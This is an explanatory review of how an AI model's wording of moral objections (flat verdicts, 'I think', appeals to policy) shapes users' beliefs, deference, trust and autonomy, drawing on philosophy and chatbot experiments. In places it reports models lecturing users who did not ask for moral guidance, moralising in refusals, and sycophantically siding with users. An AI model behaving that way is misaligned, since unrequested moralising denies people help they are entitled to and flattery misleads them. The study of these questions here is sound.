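# How an assistant's moral phrasing affects users' beliefs, autonomy and trust

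## Three ways of saying that something is wrong

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often receive requests that raise a moral question. A user may ask who was right in a family quarrel, or want help with something unkind or dishonest. An assistant can phrase an objection in different ways, and the phrasing may affect what the user believes, whether they keep thinking the matter through, whether they trust the assistant, and whether they accept its right to object. Most experiments on these effects are recent, but the philosophical argument behind them, about whether anyone should adopt a moral view on someone else's word, goes back at least to Kant.

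A flat moral assertion states a moral claim as fact, without attributing it to a speaker or source. First-person framing presents the same claim as the assistant's own view. An appeal to policy cites a rule the assistant follows, without saying whether the act is wrong.

One small case can carry the comparison. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, asked people about someone who agrees to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would fetch $300 on the internet. Suppose the seller now asks an assistant to write the uncle a message saying that the laptop has died. The assistant might reply in any of these ways:

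- Flat moral assertion: "It's wrong to tell your uncle that."
- First-person framing: "I think it's wrong to tell your uncle that."
- Appeal to policy: "My guidelines don't allow me to write messages meant to deceive someone."

The assistant could call the lie wrong and still write the message, as a friend might. But if the assistant appeals to policy, it has to refuse, because the appeal serves only to explain a refusal. An experiment comparing the policy wording with the two moral wordings therefore has to make the assistant refuse in every version. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of not getting the message.

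### What each reply asserts

*Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) defines asserting something as committing oneself to a proposition. Speakers usually do this with a declarative sentence, which states how the world is. "It's wrong to tell your uncle that" is a declarative sentence about the lie. If the lie were harmless and permissible, the sentence would be false, whatever the assistant or its makers thought.

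"I think it's wrong" is harder to pin down, because English speakers use "I think" for two jobs. Asked "What do you make of my plan?", a friend who answers "I think it's wrong" is reporting an opinion. Asked "Is it wrong?", the same friend can use the same words to answer the question about the plan, only less firmly. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle, in *Hedging and the Norm of Belief*, treat "I believe" as a hedge of this kind, meaning a phrase that weakens a claim. Wittgenstein had already called "I believe that p" a "hesitant assertion" of p, in a passage that Freitag, in *Wittgenstein on "I believe"*, tries to square with the rest of Wittgenstein's philosophy. The laptop seller, however, asked neither question. The seller asked for a message, so an unprompted "I think it's wrong" could be a statement of where the assistant stands, a cautious verdict on the lie, or plain politeness from a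 speaker with no doubts at all. (Philosophers dispute whether an assistant has views to report. The sentence has the grammar of a report either way.)

Van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony* that a hedge also changes which attitudes the hearer has warrant to form and reduces the responsibility the speaker takes on. If an assistant says flatly "it's wrong", a user who trusts it has some warrant for believing outright that the lie is wrong. If it says "I think it's wrong", the user may have warrant only for thinking that the lie is likely wrong.

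The appeal to policy is true as long as the guidelines contain such a rule, whatever the reason for it. A company might forbid deceptive messages because deception is wrong, or because its lawyers are worried. The seller can therefore accept the whole reply and still think the lie is fine. Some users will infer disapproval from the reply, though it doesn't state any.

A flat assertion that something is wrong has the same form as a statement of fact, such as "the battery is dead". *The psychology of meta-ethics* (Goodwin and Darley, 2008) is the best-known study of whether people hear it that way. In it, 50 Princeton undergraduates marked 26 statements as true, false or an opinion, and were then told that another person disagreed with some of their answers. A student who called a statement true and the other person "surely mistaken" scored 3, the most objective score, while one who called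 it an opinion on which neither need be mistaken scored 1. Factual statements averaged 2.91, ethical ones 2.56, social conventions 2.00 and matters of taste 1.34. Responses to individual ethical statements varied widely. Of the students, 61% marked it as true that robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad, but only 2% marked it as true that abortion is permissible, although on average they agreed that it is. The item closest to lying to an uncle concerned false testimony, and 56% called it an opinion. Yet when a second experiment asked whether there could be a correct answer on the same topic, 66% said there could. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019) reviews this research and concludes that most people are pluralists, who treat some moral questions as objective and others as not. Several later studies found less objectivism, including one that offered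 more alternatives to it, where about nine in ten answers were for those alternatives. Pölzler and Wright also doubt that the standard questions measure what they should. It would therefore be rash to assume that users hear "it's wrong" as a factual claim. In the case of the laptop and the uncle, some probably will, and others will hear an opinion that isn't attributed to anyone.

The evidence is a little clearer on how people judge a speaker who treats morality as factual. In *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025), 210 Americans read a survey answer from a man called John. In one version John said that a moral disagreement has at most one correct answer, and in the other that both sides can be correct by their own standards. Readers found the second John more tolerant and empathic, and preferred him as a neighbour or friend. In a follow-up where each person rated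 both kinds of speaker, the one who believed in a single correct answer seemed more serious about morality. The ratings also changed when the speaker agreed or disagreed with the reader on a particular issue. An assistant that flatly says "it's wrong" may likewise seem slightly less tolerant and empathic, and slightly more serious about morality. This is a guess, because John stated a theory of moral disagreement, which an assistant doesn't do when it calls one lie wrong.

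### Four differences at once

The three replies about the laptop differ in how confident they sound, what source they name, how strongly they suggest that the assistant has a mind, and what reasons they give.

| | Flat moral assertion | First-person framing | Appeal to policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the act is wrong | Full | Lower, if "I think" works as a hedge | None expressed |
| Named source | None | The assistant | The guidelines, and behind them a company |
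| Suggestion of a mind | A verdict, which implies a judge | A verdict, "I" and a verb of thinking | Weak: "my", but someone else made the rule |
| Reasons | None, unless the assistant adds them | None, unless the assistant adds them | A reason for refusing, not for thinking the act wrong |

The suggestion of a mind is the least obvious of the four. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) sorted the cues in chatbots' replies that can make a program seem like a person. These include the pronoun "I", friendly language, words of thinking and knowing, words of doubt such as "perhaps", and words of certainty such as "clearly". Explicit moral judgments are also cues because, in Ayad and Mitra's view, judging takes a set of values and a life in which to acquire them. On this scheme, deleting "I think" is not enough to remove the suggestion of a mind, since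 the remaining verdict is itself a cue. Hedging does not make a reply more machine-like either, because doubt also counts as a human trait. Ayad and Mitra counted the cues but did not ask readers what they inferred from them, so the scheme lists plausible causes whose effects the study did not measure.

A simple comparison of these phrasings is hard to interpret because they differ in more than one way. If "I think it's wrong" persuades fewer people than "it's wrong", the hedge could be the reason, or the word "I" may have reminded users that a chatbot was talking and led them to discount what it said. Testing "I'm certain it's wrong", which is in the first person but not hedged, and "It's probably wrong", which is hedged but not in the first person, could separate these explanations.

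Most existing experiments instead change a single feature. In their first study, Landes and colleagues gave readers identical passages of advice, telling some that ChatGPT had written them and others that the author was Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy. In their third study, they varied whether the advice came with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Changing one feature isolates its effect better than comparing the laptop replies directly would, but it also means that neither study tests "it's wrong" against "I think it's wrong". Developers can learn from the third study how reasons affect readers, but the effect of a whole wording also depends on its other features, which may have the opposite effect.

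### Taking a moral view on someone's word

Suppose the seller reads "it's wrong" and drops the plan, but can't say why it's wrong except that the assistant said so. Philosophers call this deference, which means adopting a view because the adviser holds it rather than because one sees the reasons for it. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) uses the term "pure moral testimony" for a moral claim that comes without reasons, and a flat assertion is an example. People don't usually mind relying on a friend for the fact that animals can suffer, but many find it odd to rely on the same friend for the view that eating them is wrong, even if the friend is right and knows it. This is puzzling because they seem to be turning down knowledge.

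Hills answers that the hearer gets knowledge without understanding. On Hills's account, someone who understands why something is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, supply the reasons for the conclusion, and do the last two in a similar case. A seller who understands why the lie to the uncle is wrong can work out, a month later, what to tell a buyer who asks about a cracked hinge. A seller who has only the verdict is stuck or has to ask again. Hills compares understanding to a skill, which people acquire by practice and seldom by being told. Deferring also affects the moral worth of an action. Kant contrasted two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Hills imagines someone who gives the right change only because somebody said it was right, and holds that this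 action is right but lacks moral worth, since the reasons that make it right played no part in the choice. Hills treats deferring as short of an ideal but not forbidden. Children may defer, and so may adults with good grounds for distrusting their own judgment.

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, anticipated something close to the present situation by imagining a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Howell thinks there would be something wrong with people who simply deferred to the app, even if everyone knew it to be reliable. He uses two invented characters to show that a lack of understanding cannot be the whole problem. Urkel has mastered moral theory and can justify any conclusion at length, but he has no moral intuitions and has to look up the starting points. He seems deficient despite how much he understands.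 Ursula explains herself badly and leaves the theory to others, but she reliably does the right thing and feels the right way about it. She seems a better person than Urkel, though she understands less.

Howell thinks Urkel lacks character. A virtue is a settled disposition to act, feel and believe in ways that are consistent with one another, and someone can look up a belief without drawing on that disposition. The seller may now believe that the lie is wrong but feel no reluctance to tell it. Hills replies that the same can happen to people who "just see" that something is right and do not much care. Trusting a reliable adviser might also be a first step, with the feelings following later. That seems fair, and it makes part of the dispute a question about how people change over time.

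Howell places the fault in the person rather than in the act of deferring, and concedes that someone who can learn a moral truth only by deferring, or could learn it another way only with great difficulty, should perhaps nearly always defer. How troubling deference is also depends on what the adviser supplies. Relying on someone for facts about animal suffering is harmless enough. Asking a priest to weigh values that one already holds is somewhat worse, and taking the values themselves from the priest is worst. The laptop request is probably a case of weighing values, since most people who would bother to invent an excuse already think that promises matter.

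Howell also rejects the view that deference is bad because it takes away people's autonomy. A person can freely choose to defer, and can then freely act on the answer or ignore it. This argument is hard to fault if autonomy means free choice. But the sense that matters for assistants is narrower. It is a person's capacity and opportunity to reach a moral judgment by weighing reasons, and someone can freely decide to ask the app without using that capacity. Autonomy in this sense is close to what Hills wants to protect.

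Some philosophers defend relying on other people's moral judgment. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, starts from ordinary cases. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's richer parents to pay more than Sara's. They know they stand to gain from a "yes", but not how much this has biased them, so they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. Sliwa sees nothing wrong with this, and no difference between it and a doctor asking a colleague to look at a friend's X-ray. Some people are also better at spotting unfairness because they have had more practice. Other examples make deference look bad, such as a man who phones a friend to ask whether saving a drowning child is worth a ruined suit. Sliwa argues that such cases disturb us because of what the person doesn't know, and that the man is right to call. David Enoch goes further in *Moral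 Deference*, arguing that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so they are sometimes required to defer to a moral expert. Enoch thinks deference still seems fishy because of the emotions that usually go with moral judgment and what those emotions are about. Roughly, we hope that someone who lets an uncle down minds letting him down, and does not merely mind doing whatever turns out to be "wrong".

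The laptop seller fits Sliwa's argument fairly well. The seller has $100 at stake and so is a poor judge of whether the promise still binds, while the assistant has no use for the money. But Tom and Sara's friend is useful because they don't share the couple's interest in the answer. An assistant prone to sycophancy (approving of users regardless of merit) would in effect share the user's interest. Sliwa's defence therefore applies to a chatbot only to the extent that its verdict does not depend on what the user hopes to hear.

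Neither side of this dispute objects to giving reasons. Hills accepts advice that the hearer assesses critically, and Sliwa thinks good advice can train the person who takes it. Once the assistant adds "because he is counting on you, and he would be making plans around something false", its flat assertion is no longer pure testimony. The appeal to policy contains no moral view, so it protects the seller from borrowing a moral conclusion but gives them no moral reasons to consider. The seller may still defer to it in action, which Howell calls "active" deference, as distinct from "doxastic" deference, or deference in belief.

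### What the experiments measure

No survey can observe a person's virtue, so psychologists measure things that are easier to get at.

Change of belief is the most common measure. Landes and colleagues asked people what should be done and had them answer on an unnumbered slider, scored from −50 at the selfish end to 50 at the generous end. In their first study, people answered only after reading advice, so the evidence of influence is a difference between groups who read opposite advice. In the second, people answered before and after reading the advice, which shows how much each person's answer changed.

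Reliance is whether people's answers or choices follow advice. For the laptop seller, the useful measure would be whether the uncle receives the message. Experiments seldom measure actual choices like this. They tend to use the slider again or ask people to predict whether they would follow the advice.

Trust is a stated belief that the assistant is reliable or well-meaning. Landes and colleagues measured it with ratings of how trustworthy the adviser was and how reliable its moral advice was. People can follow advice without trusting its source, and experiments on chatbots' moral advice have found such gaps between trust and reliance.

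Perceived legitimacy is the user's belief that the assistant, or the company behind it, has the right to judge or refuse as it did. A researcher can ask users about this directly. It needs a separate question because the seller might think the assistant is perfectly reliable about right and wrong and still feel that a writing tool has no right to comment on family matters. Conversely, a user may accept that a company can set rules for its product but think this particular rule is silly.

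Deference is harder to detect, because a change in someone's slider rating does not show why they changed it. Landes and colleagues look for two signs. If people defer, advice should persuade them more when they think well of the adviser, and a bare recommendation should persuade them as much as one with reasons. The second sign is inconclusive, because a bare "it's wrong" might remind the seller of reasons they already had, such as the promise and the uncle's face on hearing the news. Howell would not call that deference, since the assistant's word prompted the belief but the seller's own reasons now sustain it. People can also give some weight to the adviser and some to the argument.

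Based on Hills's six abilities, experimenters could test autonomy by asking people to explain the verdict in their own words and then giving them a similar case, but few do. More often, they ask whether people felt pushed. Reactance, the resistance people show when a message seems to limit their freedom to decide, is evidence about that feeling. It is weak evidence of how well people are reasoning, since a user can resist a good argument out of irritation.

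Epistemic dependence is a lasting reliance on the assistant's word in place of one's own judgment. A single session can't reveal it, because a seller who takes the assistant's word about one laptop may just be tired or in a hurry. To test for a habit, a researcher would have to return weeks later, ask the seller about a different promise, and see whether the seller can work out what to do without the assistant.

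## What developers ask for and how chatbots word moral answers

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are published documents that describe how each company's assistant should behave. Both companies want an assistant that raises concerns without taking over the user's decision.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the current Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, as guidance organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Human agency is the closest to the autonomy that Hills wants to protect. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, which seems to count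 against a flat "that's wrong" on a question where the model's answer wavers.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage relevant to moral advice, in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" because it replaces the user's judgment with its own and risks paternalism. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help the user reflect, for example when someone might later regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

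For the laptop seller, this would favour a reply such as "He's counting on you, and he may see the listing", which leaves the choice to the seller. The passage doesn't fit the case perfectly, because it is about what users themselves would want on reflection, while the person harmed by the lie is an uncle who isn't in the conversation. Other values cover people like him. Harm minimisation covers the foreseeable consequences of what the model does, and care covers the circumstances of those affected. Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about hard cases.

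OpenAI's updated rulebook also drops most of its rules about style and calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Mowshowitz objects that the deleted material included sections on loving humanity and being curious, which go beyond style. Presumably the choice between "it's wrong" and "I think it's wrong" now depends more on training and the conversation than on written instructions.

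In February 2025, OpenAI asked its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" while giving critical feedback when appropriate. An older edition of the Spec, from October 2025, listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals (OpenAI, 2025). A rule cited in a refusal could therefore have been there to protect OpenAI.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 addresses moralising more directly, listing lectures to people who haven't asked for moral guidance among the faults of an over-cautious assistant. Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to help people reach conclusions by their own reasoning. On questions that divide reasonable people, such as the ethics of abortion, Claude should by default act like a professional who deals with the public and not volunteer an opinion. If asked for one, Claude may decline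 while acknowledging that it has a view. When it refuses a request, it should say so, but it needn't always explain why.

Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Mowshowitz thinks the October revision, if anything, widened the gap. This difference matters for first-person framing, though chatbots' actual refusals don't follow the pattern it would suggest. "I think it's wrong" is a natural reply from a model whose company sets out to give it a character with values of its own, while citing the principle would seem more natural for a model that is mainly given principles to follow.

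### Verdicts on everyday quarrels

Ayad and Mitra studied how chatbots respond when a user asks outright for a moral verdict. In their hypothetical example, a man called Jason wore a dirty T-shirt to his nephew's birthday party, fell out with his sister-in-law over it, and wants to know whether he was wrong. The researchers based their queries on 23 posts from the Reddit forum *Am I the Asshole*, where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was at fault. They chose low-stakes quarrels on which no verdict had won more than 60% of the vote. GPT-4.1 Mini then wrote three new queries for each combination of dilemma type and relationship, using ten relationships such as partner or coworker, for a total of 690. Two people checked 100 of these and found that 85 read like human writing and fitted the intended type.

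Ayad and Mitra gave the queries to GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Meta's Llama. No model declined to answer on the ground that a language model can't judge such things. They counted a reply as full compliance if it stated who was right or wrong, as in "You were not in the wrong", and as partial compliance if it offered only perspectives and advice. Gemini gave an explicit verdict in about 65% of its replies, and the other three models did so less often.

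The two categories are hard to tell apart. Another model, GPT-5 Nano, sorted the responses and matched human labels 87% of the time. But the two human annotators agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the researchers settled disagreements in favour of "full compliance". The 65% figure may therefore be a little high.

Ayad and Mitra counted the replies that contained any first-person pronoun outside quotation marks. Gemini used one in about 84% of replies and GPT-4.1 Mini in about 12%. The count includes sentences that express no moral view, such as "I understand this may be difficult" and "We like to feel appreciated", so the 84% doesn't measure how often Gemini said things like "I think you were wrong". Combined with the share of Gemini's replies that gave a verdict, it implies that at least 48% contained both a verdict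 and a first-person pronoun, though perhaps in different sentences. GPT-4.1 Mini could have framed a verdict in the first person in at most about 12% of its replies.

GPT-4.1 Mini also scored highest of the four for warmth and human-like style. It wrote sentences such as "It sounds like your feelings are completely valid", so a chatbot can evidently sound friendly without using "I".

The study's count of tentative words has a similar limitation. In every model, more than half of the replies contained over five words such as "maybe" or "perhaps". But these words may only hedge advice, as in "Perhaps a direct conversation would help", in a reply that opens with a firm verdict.

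These four models date from 2024 and 2025. The counts that include models from 2026 cover refusals, where the user asked for help with something harmful rather than for a moral opinion.

### Moral language inside refusals

Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed how a collection of chatbot refusals expressed approval and disapproval. The refusals tended to begin by expressing regret and then tell the user what is "important" and "not appropriate". These phrases work like flat moral assertions, since "not appropriate" doesn't indicate whose standard the request fails to meet.

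Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, counted such features on a larger scale. They sent 200 harmful requests, in 14 categories from violent crime to specialised advice, to 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and Grok 4.20. In 77% of cases, the model replied but did not do what the user asked. GPT-5.5 classified these refusals by the reason they gave, and matched the human classification in 72 of 77 test cases. The refusal categories are based on an idea from the study of human refusals that the excuse a speaker chooses also determines who takes the blame for the refusal. The replies below are invented to fit the laptop request.

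| Reason given | A matching reply to the laptop seller | Who takes the blame | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | "That would deceive your uncle, so I won't write it." | The user, for asking | 70% |
| None | "I can't help with that." | Left open | 23% |
| Policy | "My guidelines don't allow that." | An outside authority | 6% |
| Capacity | "I'm only a program, so I can't speak for you." | The assistant | 1% |

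So the appeal to policy, which many people probably think of as the standard chatbot refusal, was rare. The exceptions to the ethical style were three older models, GPT-4o and two Llamas, most of whose refusals gave no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals, and ethics was the main reason for GPT-5.3 too. Whatever separates the two companies' documents, it did not make OpenAI's model prefer citing rules. (Li and colleagues collected these replies before the October revision of the Spec.)

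The 70% covers more than moral assertions, because Li and colleagues also counted refusals as ethical if they cited harm or illegality. Saying a request is illegal is different from saying it is wrong. A separate count comes closer to measuring moral assertions, because it includes only refusals that explicitly present the request as wrong in some way, such as rude, toxic, unethical or illegal. The rate was lowest, at around 40%, for requests about suicide and self-harm. Li and colleagues still find this worrying, because people considering suicide or self-harm are often already ashamed and clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude.

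The refusals were also blunt. About 90% said outright that the model would not do the task. The other 10% implied the refusal or expressed reluctance or discomfort, so wording like "I'm not comfortable writing that" appeared in at most about a tenth of refusals. No model hedged a refusal, but this count covers only hedges attached to the refusal itself, so "I think this could hurt someone, and I won't help" might not count as hedged.

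OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. The apologetic openings that Zappavigna describes therefore seem typical of older models, but the moral language has remained. In 55% of refusals the model proposed another topic or task, and in 39% it provided a safer kind of help.

It is unclear how much of this applies to milder requests. A model that condemns a request for help with a stabbing might write the message to the uncle without comment. Models turned down 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialised advice. Li and colleagues also did not ask any users how the refusals made them feel.

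### How steady the verdicts are

Firm wording is easier to justify if the assistant would give the same answer to the same story told slightly differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) read each post and either blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. A fifth model then rewrote the posts, and the four judged them again. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that every one kept the underlying conflict.

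When these models judged the same post twice, their verdicts differed in about 8% of cases on average. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, no more than that background rate. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%.

"Point of view" is a slightly misleading name for what changed, because most of the effect can't come from the switch to the third person. When the narrator became "the main person", 27.3% of verdicts changed. But 21.3% changed even when the narrator was still "I" and the rewrite only removed the forum's special vocabulary and ended with "Am I at fault?". Perhaps the forum's language prompts a model to answer the way people on the forum would.

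Across all the rewrites, 58% of altered verdicts changed whether the narrator was blamed. In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models found no one at fault. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic". Such self-defence also slightly increased the blame that narrators received on average, whereas a flattering model would have agreed with them.

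The way the researchers asked for a verdict mattered as much as the story. In a smaller sample, balanced across the kinds of verdict, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) changed 22.5%. When the models received only the story, with no instruction to judge it, 55% of verdicts changed. This figure is rough, because another model had to infer verdicts from free-form advice, and even human annotators agreed on only 66% of such cases. The effect is clearer in how often the models blamed the narrator, which was 38% of cases when they were told to give a verdict first and 9% when they received only the story. Models given only the story mostly offered sympathy and practical suggestions.

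An ordinary chat is probably closest to the last condition. The same assistant may therefore comfort a user who describes a quarrel and blame another who describes the same quarrel and asks for a judgment, and neither would know about the other's answer.

Verdicts against the other party were the steadiest, changing in only 8.9% of cases. Verdicts against the narrator changed in 29.8%, verdicts that everyone was at fault in 50.6%, and verdicts that no one was in 54.0%. On these figures, an assistant has better grounds for firmly saying "she was wrong to do that" than "nobody did anything wrong". But steadiness is only a minimum requirement, because a sycophantic assistant that sided with the user every time would be perfectly steady. Verdicts against the other party are also the ones users would most like to hear, and they were the most common, at 56% of the original judgments.

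Models from different companies also disagreed at times. On average, any two of the four gave the same verdict on about 71% of posts, so a user could have got a different answer from another company's model roughly three times in ten.

The explanations didn't become more cautious when the verdicts became less reliable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured confidence by counting words such as "clearly", subtracting words of doubt such as "perhaps", and dividing by length. Among the rewrites, changes in point of view unsettled verdicts most, but they slightly raised the explanations' confidence scores. The increase was at most about one word in 1,200, too small for a reader to notice.

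Models that reason at length before answering were not much better. Their verdicts changed in 19.4% of cases. When a model's written reasoning showed it re-checking its conclusion under all three ways of asking, its verdicts matched across all three only 38% of the time, compared with 76% when it never re-checked. A developer could in principle use this re-checking to decide when an answer needs a hedge.

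So a flat "it's wrong" seems warranted in clear cases but overconfident in many of the quarrels people bring to chatbots. The lie to the uncle is probably one of the clearer cases, though no one has tested it this way. The models in this study are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

### Whether an assistant should say "I think"

An assistant's moral verdicts are unsteady, which is a reason to hedge them, but "probably" can express that doubt without the first person. The dispute over "I think" concerns what the phrase suggests about the assistant itself.

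Ayad and Mitra's case against it begins with the user's question. People normally ask questions they think the listener can answer, so when Jason asks who was wrong, he assumes that the chatbot can judge. On this view only humans judge, so Jason has treated the chatbot as human, perhaps without noticing. If the chatbot replies with a verdict, it confirms this assumption, and "I understand why" confirms it again. He might come to think of the program as a friend, rely on it too much, or be more easily misled by it. Ayad and Mitra want designers to find ways to correct the misunderstanding, but they don't conclude that chatbots should refuse such questions, since people who ask for advice usually need some.

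The first step is open to doubt. People consult horoscopes and toss coins over personal decisions without believing that either has a mind, and Jason may only want to know what most people would say about the T-shirt. Ayad and Mitra acknowledge their assumption that the rules of conversation between people also apply between people and machines. The second step depends on what counts as judging. Training gives a chatbot some stable tendencies to approve and disapprove, and whether applying them is moral judgment or only resembles it is partly a matter of definition.

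A larger problem is that a verdict given without "I think" also suggests that the chatbot has a mind. The argument therefore supports offering considerations without a verdict, or telling users plainly what kind of system is answering them, but it gives little support for just deleting "I think".

Supporters of first-person wording can reply that impersonal wording also misleads. By OpenAI's own account, reported by Newsroom America, the company writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. A model from a company that makes different choices may well reach a different moral verdict. "It's wrong" hides the developer's role and presents one product's output as fact, while "I think it's wrong" at least shows that the claim belongs to a particular speaker, whom someone else might contradict. Li and colleagues hold that a model that refuses on ethical grounds implicitly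 endorses the judgment as its own, whereas one that cites a rule shirks responsibility for the refusal. If that is right, leaving out "I" makes the endorsement less visible without removing it.

The first person can mislead in other ways. When a person says "I think", listeners usually assume that the speaker has considered the matter and would give the same answer tomorrow. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the models they tested often would not. The phrase also leaves out the company that trained the model. An appeal to policy points to the company but doesn't address whether the act is wrong. An assistant could cover more of this by telling the seller, "I'm trained to object to lies like this one, and the reason here is that your uncle is relying on you." That is clumsy, but it gives both the origin of the objection and a reason the seller can assess.

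The disagreement is largely about what users infer, which researchers could measure. They could show people the three laptop replies and ask where the objection came from, whether a rival company's assistant would agree, and whether the assistant cares about the uncle. Ayad and Mitra's worry is justified if "I think" makes people credit the program with feelings, and the response to that worry is also justified if "it's wrong" makes people expect every assistant to agree. Both could easily be true. For now, the case against the first person looks strongest for phrases that claim feelings or a life, such as "I'd be hurt if I were him", and much weaker for a plain "I think".

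## Moral advice without an argument: the trolley experiments

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander on a footbridge over the track can stop it only by pushing a large stranger into its path, which would kill him. In the switch dilemma, the bystander can instead divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their total consequences, tend to accept the sacrifice in both cases. Kantians object to pushing the stranger because it uses him as a means to save the others. Most people would divert the trolley but wouldn't push the stranger.

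Neither case is much like selling a laptop to an uncle, but researchers have used both to test whether a chatbot's verdict changes people's moral judgments, and whether the verdict has to come with an argument to do so.

### The first experiment

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways, and ChatGPT argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind. A week later, they showed each of 1,851 Americans one of the six answers and one of the two trolley dilemmas. Some participants were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot", and others that it came from a "moral advisor". They then judged whether the sacrifice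 was right. ChatGPT's answers were about sacrificing one person for five in general, so participants given the footbridge dilemma had to apply them to pushing a man off a bridge.

Judgments followed the advice in both dilemmas. In the footbridge dilemma, 63% of those who saw ChatGPT argue for the sacrifice approved of pushing the man, compared with 25% of those who saw it argue against. With the moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%.

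Krügel and colleagues concluded that knowing the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. That seems right for the switch. On the footbridge, however, the gap between the two kinds of advice was 38 points for ChatGPT and 55 for the moral advisor, and the difference between these gaps narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). People may well have discounted the chatbot's advice somewhat, though it still had a large effect.

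These results come from the 767 participants who could say afterwards who had advised them and in which direction. As planned in advance, the researchers excluded the 59% who got at least one of these wrong. This rule makes sense if the aim is to study people who took the advice in. But people who remember advice are probably also the ones it affected most, so the average effect on everyone who saw it was presumably smaller.

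### How the researchers measured underestimation

Krügel and colleagues also asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. This figure proves little by itself, because it could be roughly accurate. The 38-point gap for ChatGPT's advice on the footbridge implies that at least 38% of people would have answered differently if they had read the opposite advice. But for each of those people, one of the two kinds of advice matched what they would have said anyway. Since participants were randomly assigned one kind, the advice need only have changed about 19% of answers.

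Better evidence comes from combining each person's judgment with their reply, which implies how they thought they would have judged without advice. For example, someone who approved of pushing the man but said they would otherwise have judged differently counts as disapproving. Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, the groups should have started with much the same views. If participants could tell whether the advice had moved them, these hypothetical judgments would have been about the same in every group. Instead, the hypothetical judgments still shifted toward the advice, in both dilemmas and with both sources. The shift was detectably smaller than in the actual judgments only for the moral advisor in the footbridge dilemma.

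People were poor at telling whether the advice had changed their own answer. One possible reason is that a view can seem obvious once someone has adopted it, so they assume they always held it. Participants were less confident about others than about themselves. Only 67% thought the others would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the other participants. Developers therefore can't find out whether an assistant's moral remarks influence users just by asking those users.

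### Taking the argument away

All six answers in the first experiment contained arguments, so the experiment couldn't show whether it was the arguments that persuaded people. The same three researchers tested this in May 2023 with 1,269 people. They described the results in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) and published them in 2026 as *Justification optional*. The follow-up used only the footbridge dilemma and again took its advice from ChatGPT's answers of December 2022. Each participant read advice for or against the sacrifice, with or without an argument, attributed to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor.

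| Experiment and named source | Argument included? | Approved of pushing when advised to | Approved when advised against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, ChatGPT | Yes | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| First, moral advisor | Yes | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| Follow-up, ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Follow-up, ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Removing the argument did not weaken ChatGPT's advice. The gap was 11 points wider without the argument, but a difference that large could be chance if the eight groups were about equal in size. On the same assumption, the argument would have widened the gap by only about three points even at the favourable end of the usual margin of error. Participants did not accept the moral advisor's advice more readily with an argument either.

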